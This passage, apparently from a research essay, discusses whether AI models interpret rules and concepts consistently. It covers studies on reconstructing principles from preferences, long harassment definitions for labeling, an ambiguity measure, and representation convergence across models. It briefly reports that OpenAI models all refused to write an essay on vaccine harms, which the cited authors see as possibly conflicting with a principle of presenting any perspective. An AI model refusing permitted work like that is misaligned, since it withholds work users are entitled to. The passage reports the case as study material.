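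Models can also agree for reasons other than the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with the specification's principle of presenting any perspective, although another principle calls for factual accuracy. If the two principles do conflict here, something else, such as shared training, led every model to favor the same one.

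### From examples to rules and back

In principle, deriving rules from a large set of people's actual choices could avoid vagueness. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. An AI read pairs of responses, saw which one people preferred and wrote a list of principles to explain the choices. The researchers then applied the list to new pairs in different ways. An AI judge could read the whole list and decide, or a program could count how many principles favored each response.

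Given the same principles, the AI judge and the vote count chose the same response only 73% of the time. The list didn't say what to do when principles conflicted, such as when one favored a correct answer and another favored a short one. Clifford and colleagues stress that such a disagreement measures how much the list left open and doesn't make either method wrong.

Different models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favored 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. So only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement seem to come from changing the model, and much of the rest may be inconsistency that would remain with a single model.

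The researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote others using counterexamples, which raised agreement between the AI judge and the vote count to 78%. But the judge still predicted only about 65% of people's choices, and quite different lists of principles could predict them about equally well. The choices were therefore consistent with several lists, and each list could be applied in several ways.

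*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a related problem with telling a model to be "just", a word whose interpretation varies with culture, language and era. It suggests combining principles with diverse examples. This should help, because the principles can rule out some accidental patterns in the examples and the examples can clarify the principles, but a new case may still fall outside both.

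### How much longer rules can settle

Very detailed rules can remove most disagreement about everyday cases. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime for Cisco. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long and includes decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. They asked several models to classify real conversations using either the full definition or a one-paragraph definition. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harassment.

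| Model | Disagreements per 1,000 with a paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000 with the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, the full document reduced disagreement by a factor of about 57, the largest improvement in the study. Disagreement rates are low partly because harassment is rare in ordinary conversations and most cases are clear.

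Capacity also made a difference. On a different set of conversations, three people reading the full definition of nonviolent crime disagreed roughly 30% of the time, while three leading models disagreed roughly 8% of the time. Berlin and Swanda think people fall back on intuition because the document is too long to keep in mind. The smallest model also missed many of the exceptions. This resembles the warehouse worker's problem with prime numbers.

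However, the document partly reflects choices the team made. Cisco's earlier definitions conflicted on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Models that later agree on such a case are following that ruling, so their agreement doesn't show that "harassment" always had this exact boundary.

Even the long documents left 191 disagreements among the three leading models. In a sample that was checked, most were genuinely ambiguous, and the models cited real but different provisions. For example, one rule might count a slur as hate speech while another exempted educational uses. The documents also used labels such as "high" or "moderate" to set how cautious models should be, but the models interpreted these labels differently. The remaining rules about how to apply rules were also vague.

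How open a rule looks also depends on who tests it and with which cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits. If x is the average judgment on a case, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the disagreement is

d = 4x(1 − x)

which is 0 when everyone gives the same clear verdict and 1 when they are evenly split. A rule's score is the average over all the cases. Suppose a group of people judge "put the toys away" on the babysitter's sixteen kinds of object. If they are unanimous about the twelve clear ones and evenly split on the other four, the instruction scores 4/16 = 0.25. If nobody thinks to ask about the other four, it scores 0.

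Dong and colleagues accept that their scores are relative in this way and use them only to compare rules tested on the same cases. A low score is good evidence that a rule works for those cases and that group. But if the group is several models from one company, they may all agree because of their shared training, which is why Berlin and Swanda compared models from different companies.

### Whether capable models come to share representations

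There is some evidence that models become more alike internally as they improve, which might lead them to extend goals in the same way. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and tends to give similar inputs similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

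In their main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, called its neighbors. A language model does the same for the captions, and the score is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. They found that better language models had more neighbors in common with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far larger collections. For one pair of models, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pictures but only 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still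 agreed as the collection grew. Better language models had tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend leveled off among recent ones. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different weakness, which is that larger networks can look similar by chance because they have more numbers to compare and more layers in which to find a match. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that the captions no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for it, a measure of overall similarity no longer rose steadily with language ability, and its correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They suggest that networks converge on which things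 are close to one another but not on how far apart those things are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some use exact distances and others only relations such as "nearest". Similarly, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the rival studies reach different conclusions because they apply tests of different strength. For example, looking for ten neighbors in a larger collection is a stricter test because those neighbors are closer. They also found that the correction for chance can remove the overall trend when researchers pick the best-matching layers, but that the trend keeps its direction when they compare fixed layers. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open.

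*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Models that learn from overlapping data could also share its omissions and mistakes.

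### From a shared representation to a shared goal

Even if two agents' representations converged perfectly, the agents could still draw a concept's boundary in different places. Suppose two officials' computers represent every forest identically, by its age. The distances between forests are then the same in both representations, so they pass the strictest test of similarity. But one computer could still classify a forest as old at 120 years and the other at 200, because the representation doesn't determine where "old" begins.

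A shared boundary would not ensure a shared goal either. Two CoinRun agents might both tell the coin from the right-hand wall in every picture, while one heads for the coin and the other for the wall. ACE's two candidate rewards came from the same experience of the game, and a person had to choose between them.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others. Natural latents have a similar limitation with rare cases. Close agreement between models on ordinary photographs is therefore little evidence that they would agree about copied minds or transplanted forests.

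Shared representations would still make refinement easier. A person can tell a machine to judge by the face rather than the word only if the machine distinguishes faces from words in roughly the way people do. The evidence for such agreement is strongest for broad categories, such as cars and faces, and weaker for the fine distinctions that borderline cases often depend on.
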